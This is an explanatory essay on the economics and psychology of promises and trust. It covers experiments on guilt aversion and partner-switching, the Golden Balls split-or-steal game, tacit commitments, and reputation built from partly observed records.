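Charness and Dufwenberg attribute the improvement to guilt about disappointing people. If A is 80% sure that B will roll, A expects $8 and is disappointed by that amount if B doesn't. Rolling costs B $4. If B feels each dollar of A's disappointment as a loss of 50 cents, B will therefore roll when B thinks A is more than 80% sure. A promise gives B more reason to roll because B knows it raises A's expectation. In their account, A's trust that B will roll helps cause B to do so.

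The experimenters paid people for accurate guesses about each other's beliefs. In the $5 version with messages, people who rolled guessed, on average, that those who had trusted them put the chance of a roll at 73%. Those who didn't roll guessed 45%. This fits the guilt account, but people who meant to roll anyway may have assumed that others could tell.

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) switched partners to separate the effect of making a promise from the effect of the partner's expectation. In Jena, Germany, 192 students played eight rounds. Each round, pairs exchanged messages, usually promising each other to roll, and then the computer chose one person in each pair to decide. In half the pairs, the computer gave the decider a new partner, who had been chatting with someone else. Deciders knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation.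 The partners didn't know, so those who had received a promise expected a roll just as much after a switch as without one.

Deciders chose the option that helped their partner 73% of the time when they had promised that partner themselves, and 54% of the time when they had a new partner who had a promise from somebody else. Their beliefs about what the partner expected were similar in both cases, so a wish to avoid disappointing expectations can't alone explain the difference. Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word.

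In *Promises and partner-switch*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2023) then added the same switch to the original game, ran it with 226 students in Rome, and got the opposite result.

| Who had promised what | Jena: rolled | Rome: rolled |
|---|---|---|
| The decider had promised this partner | 73% | 74% |
| The decider had promised someone else, and this partner had a promise from another person | 54% | 70% |
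| The decider had promised someone else, and this partner had no promise | 52% | 59% |
| The decider had made no promise and kept the same partner | 52% | 29% |

In Rome, deciders treated a stranger's promise almost like their own, and rolled less often for partners who had received no promise and so expected less. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the conversations explain why the results differed from Jena's. In Jena, both people could write and neither knew who would decide, so they could agree that each would roll if chosen to decide. In Rome, one person sent a single message to a partner who couldn't reply. People may feel bound by an agreement in a way they don't by a one-sided promise. This is plausible, but the experiments differed in both the game and the messages, so they can't show which difference mattered.

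The Rome figures also suggest that a promise is evidence of what sort of person made it. Among deciders whose new partner had a promise from someone else, those who had themselves made a promise rolled 70% of the time and those who hadn't rolled 31% of the time, though neither group had promised this partner anything. In Jena, both groups rolled 54% of the time, but about four messages in five there contained a promise, so making one was little evidence of what sort of person the decider was.

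Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, varied how strongly people could expect payment while keeping the promise fixed. They had 280 students in Los Angeles play in pairs. One student could write to the other, who couldn't reply but then decided whether to trust the writer. A random device next set the chance that the writer would be able to pay at either five in six or one in six, and both students knew which. Writers then decided how much of a possible $12 to give if they turned out to be able to pay. Those who had made a promise gave $7.08 on average when the chance was five in six and $6.48 when it was one in six. Among those who had promised nothing, the difference was not statistically significant.

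The 60-cent effect is modest. People who had promised gave about $2.16 more than those who hadn't, although that gap also reflects who chooses to promise. Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people mind failing to meet others' expectations mainly when their own promise supports those expectations. In *Promises, Expectations, and Social Cooperation*, Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer (2019) found that promises and expectations had separate effects, and that expectations mattered whether or not a promise had created them.

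Ederer and Stremitzer advise people who have received a promise to remind the other side that they are counting on it. The reminder seems to work only if there was a promise, because when only A could write in the California experiment, B rolled no more often than without messages. The wording matters too. In *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008), senders could only pass on a ready-made promise or stay silent, and people behaved much as they did without messages, so A learns little about B's reliability by getting B to agree to a promise that B didn't word.

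### Split or steal

The British game show *Golden Balls* tested promises with much more money at stake. In the final round, two contestants talk and then each secretly choose a ball marked "split" or "steal." If both split, they share the prize. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012) studied this round, in which the prize averaged over $20,000. Stealing never earns less than splitting, but about 53% of contestants chose to split.

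Nearly anyone on the show can say they will split, so listeners need to know which statements to believe. In *Malleable Lies*, Turmunkh, van den Assem and van Dolder (2019) sorted statements by whether they were explicit and whether they were unconditional. "I will split" is both. "I'll split if you do" adds a condition, and "I'd hate to see either of us go home with nothing" only implies an intention. They expected people who dislike lying but mean to steal to choose words that they could later interpret as true. Contestants who made conditional or implicit statements were less likely to split.

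This makes m harder to compare with a, because the contestant has left open what m is. A bargaining partner can respond by asking for a plain answer. That gives scrupulous people a reason to reveal themselves, but asking doesn't help against someone who lies comfortably, and plain answers might become less informative if everyone began asking for them.

Observers do learn something from such talk. In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven had people watch a television game of the same type and estimate the chance that each player would cooperate. The estimates were about 7 percentage points higher for players who cooperated than for those who didn't. The observers also correctly expected players who volunteered a promise to be more cooperative. But a gap that small would rarely change an observer's decision unless they were already nearly undecided.

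Nick Corrigan, the show's best-known contestant, told Ibrahim Hussein that he would steal whatever happened, and that if Ibrahim split, he would give him half the money after the show. The two men, who both appear in Radiolab's *The Golden Rule* (2023), were playing for £13,600, according to Neatorama's *Game Theory in Action in a Game Show* (2012). The University of Puget Sound's *Heart of Gold* recounts that Ibrahim proposed that they both split, that Nick refused, and that the unedited argument lasted about 45 minutes. Then both chose split. Although Ibrahim had given a speech about the value of a man's word, *Heart of Gold* reports that he answered "no, never" when asked later whether he would have split if he had known that Nick was going to.

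| Contestant | What the other expected (p) | What he announced (m) | What he did (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick | Steal | Steal | Split |
| Ibrahim | Split, presumably | Split | Split |

Ibrahim was honest and Nick wasn't by the test m = a, which compares each signal with the corresponding action. The test does not capture that Ibrahim had meant to steal when he promised to split, and kept his word only because Nick left him no better choice. It also does not capture that Ibrahim received the £6,800 Nick had told him he would get, even though Nick's announcement about the ball was false.

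Nick's tactic worked by changing what Ibrahim could gain from stealing. If Ibrahim had believed Nick would split, he could have expected £13,600 from stealing and £6,800 from splitting. Once he believed Nick would steal, he could expect nothing from stealing, so splitting was the better choice as long as there was any chance that Nick would share the money afterwards. The Society Pages notes that the rules didn't include this option but couldn't prevent it.

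Splitting could be Ibrahim's better choice even if he wasn't certain what Nick would do. Let q be the chance, in Ibrahim's view, that Nick would steal, and r the chance that Nick would share the prize if he stole. Splitting pays Ibrahim £6,800 if Nick splits, or if Nick steals and shares. Stealing pays him £13,600, but only if Nick splits. Splitting is better if q × r is greater than 1 − q. If Ibrahim thought there was a 50% chance that Nick's offer to share was true, he should have split if he was more than two thirds sure that Nick would steal. If he gave the offer only a 10% chance, he needed to be about 91% sure.

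So Ibrahim needed very little trust in Nick's promise to share, as long as he firmly believed the threat to steal. Nick refused every compromise because agreeing to split would have lowered q. He also chose the split ball, which delivered the promised share without anyone having to trust him after the show. The tactic would be harder to repeat, because a contestant who had seen the episode would assign a lower q after the same announcement and might do better to steal.

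### Partners who already trust

A good reputation can reduce the effort a partner makes. In *Taking others for granted*, Btesh, Lagnado and Gerstenberg asked 99 British and American adults to imagine that a character had asked them to deliver something, such as a letter, on their way to a work meeting. The longest road made them very late but showed the character that they were delivering it. The shortest got them there on time but showed the character that they weren't delivering it. On a middle road they could deliver it or not, and the character couldn't tell which.

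The character's face showed how much it trusted the participant. Participants delivered the item 50% of the time to characters who already trusted them, 79% of the time to neutral ones and 77% of the time to distrustful ones. They also delivered more often to characters whose opinion changed easily (79%) than to those whose opinion never changed (63%).

Btesh and colleagues explain this with a model in which people value their own gain, the other party's gain, and how close the other party's opinion of them is to the one they want. A helpful act does little to improve that opinion if the other party already thinks well of them or won't change its mind. The full model accounted for 62% of the variation in choices, compared with 25% for a model without the concern for opinion.

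Participants received the same fee whatever they chose, and nobody actually lost a letter. Btesh and colleagues acknowledge that a smile is an imprecise sign of trust, since people can trust someone they are annoyed with. The result is therefore better evidence of how people think about impressions than of how they would treat a trusting partner when money is at stake.

This result also seems to conflict with the experiments on guilt, in which people did more for partners who expected more, possibly because the participants here had promised nothing. The characters' trust was a good opinion of them, which they could use up, whereas the students in Los Angeles had encouraged a particular expectation. If that is right, A should ask a partner it trusts for a specific promise instead of relying on goodwill. A should also let B see that its opinion can still change, because B has little reason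 to protect an opinion that is fixed. The participants who paid most attention to whether opinions could change gave up on distrustful characters they couldn't win over.

### Commitments that nobody states

Many commitments involve no signal. A person who borrows a pen at a bank to sign a form doesn't promise to return it, but both borrower and lender understand that the borrower will, and the lender may protest if the borrower walks off with it. Melkonyan, Zeitoun and Chater (2021), in *The Cognitive Foundations of Tacit Commitments*, argue that people are tacitly committed to whatever they would clearly have agreed to if they had discussed it. Each person works out the agreement by imagining the negotiation, and expects the other to reach the same result. This account extends Misyak and Chater's idea of virtual bargaining to dealings that unfold over time.

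Standard theory has trouble explaining dealings that rest on trust. Two farmers could take turns helping with each other's harvest, but whoever is due to help on the last day would gain by staying at home. The other foresees this and has no reason to help on the day before, and so on back to the first day. Threatening to punish a farmer who stays at home doesn't help if, when the time came, the wronged farmer would be better off not carrying out the threat.

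Melkonyan and colleagues suppose that people judge a possible agreement cautiously. Each person considers how they would do if both kept it and how they would do if the other broke it for personal gain, then judges the agreement by the worse outcome. Suppose farmers A and B each need five days of help with their harvest. A farmer gains 3 from each day of help received and loses 1 for each day given. If they alternate, with A helping first, each gains 10 when both keep to the plan, and A still gains 7 if B stays at home on the last day. But if A gives all five days first and B then gives none, A loses 5. A would therefore agree to alternate but refuse to give all the help first, even though the two plans are worth the same if both farmers are reliable.

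A's trust here rests partly on limiting what B can take. A could likewise divide the concession that began this section into ten small ones, each conditional on B's previous concession. The theory explains why the farmers would start, since the arrangement is worth having even if B deserts at the end. It is less clear about why a selfish B would turn up on the final day.

In a tacit commitment, each side relies on a prediction, rather than a signal, of what both would agree to, and treats a failure to act on that prediction much like a broken promise. This works for pens because almost everyone imagines the same agreement. It works less well for dividing a surplus when the parties have different ideas of fairness. In Roth's experiments with lottery tickets, one player could imagine agreeing to split the tickets evenly while the other imagined agreeing to equalize expected winnings. Each would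 then accuse the other of breaking a commitment that the other did not think they had made.

People who make a commitment also have to predict which excuses for breaking it the other person would accept. In Chennells and Michael's example, James has agreed to walk in the park with Giulia on Saturday morning, but wakes to find a burst pipe or, in another version, an exciting new acquaintance making breakfast. If he can't find his phone to ask Giulia to release him, Chennells and Michael argue, he imagines negotiating with her and how she would feel, and the feeling this produces in him moves him to go or stay. He may well conclude that Giulia would excuse him for dealing with the pipe but resent him for staying to have breakfast. When A takes B's word in a bargain, A is similarly trusting B to judge which excuses A would have accepted.

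### What can a partly visible record establish?

Past conduct is the most obvious basis for predicting a partner, but outsiders often see what someone did without seeing what prompted it. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2024) studies a country that wants a reputation for fighting back only when attacked. Each possible attacker knows how often the country has fought, but not whether it was responding to attacks. If it fought half the time, it may have retaliated against every attack or fought at random. Only the first policy deters attacks, because fighting at random gives neighbours no reason to hold back.

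Luo and Wolitzky show that outsiders who know only how often a country fights can sometimes work out when it fights, by considering which policy would lose it the least. Suppose peace is worth 1 to the country. It loses 0.3 by fighting if someone has attacked, because it would have suffered anyway, and 0.8 if nobody has. To build up a record of fighting half the time, it does best to fight when attacked. Outsiders can work this out, so they can infer its policy from how often it fights. But if it would lose only 0.2 from an unprovoked war, perhaps because the neighbour is unprepared, and 0.5 from retaliating, it would rather build the same record by fighting when nobody has attacked, and that record would deter no one.

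If the country recognises an attack 95% of the time and is patient enough, it can secure about 0.95 per period in the favourable case, but it gets only about 0.53 in the unfavourable case if its neighbours initially think it is very unlikely to be committed to retaliation.

A bargainer who wants a reputation for refusing unfair offers is in a better position than the second country. Suppose others see that B's talks sometimes fail but never learn what the other side had offered. Refusing $3 costs B $3 and refusing $5 costs it $5, so if B refuses any offers, it would refuse the low ones. Later partners can reasonably infer that B's occasional failed talks were refusals of low offers. This would support B's policy of sometimes refusing low offers, which depends on proposers recognising it.

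The same reasoning applies to a record of statements. Suppose B tells about half its customers that its costs have risen and it can't lower the price. Customers tell each other what B said but never see its accounts. If they know that costs rise about half the time, B can't make the claim much more often without revealing that it sometimes lies, but it could still make the claim when its costs haven't risen and omit it when they have. Luo and Wolitzky show that even a small disadvantage to lying can be enough to prevent this, because B then prefers to make the claim when it is true.

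This partly answers the difficulty with Barta's conditional, where years of cooperation couldn't show whether a partner would cooperate with anyone or only with those who reciprocated. A listener who knows what the partner stands to lose may be able to rule out one of these policies. The inference also depends on what listeners believed at the start. If they think a partner who ignores its incentives is about as likely to fight at random as to retaliate, they may never conclude from the country's record that it fights only when attacked.
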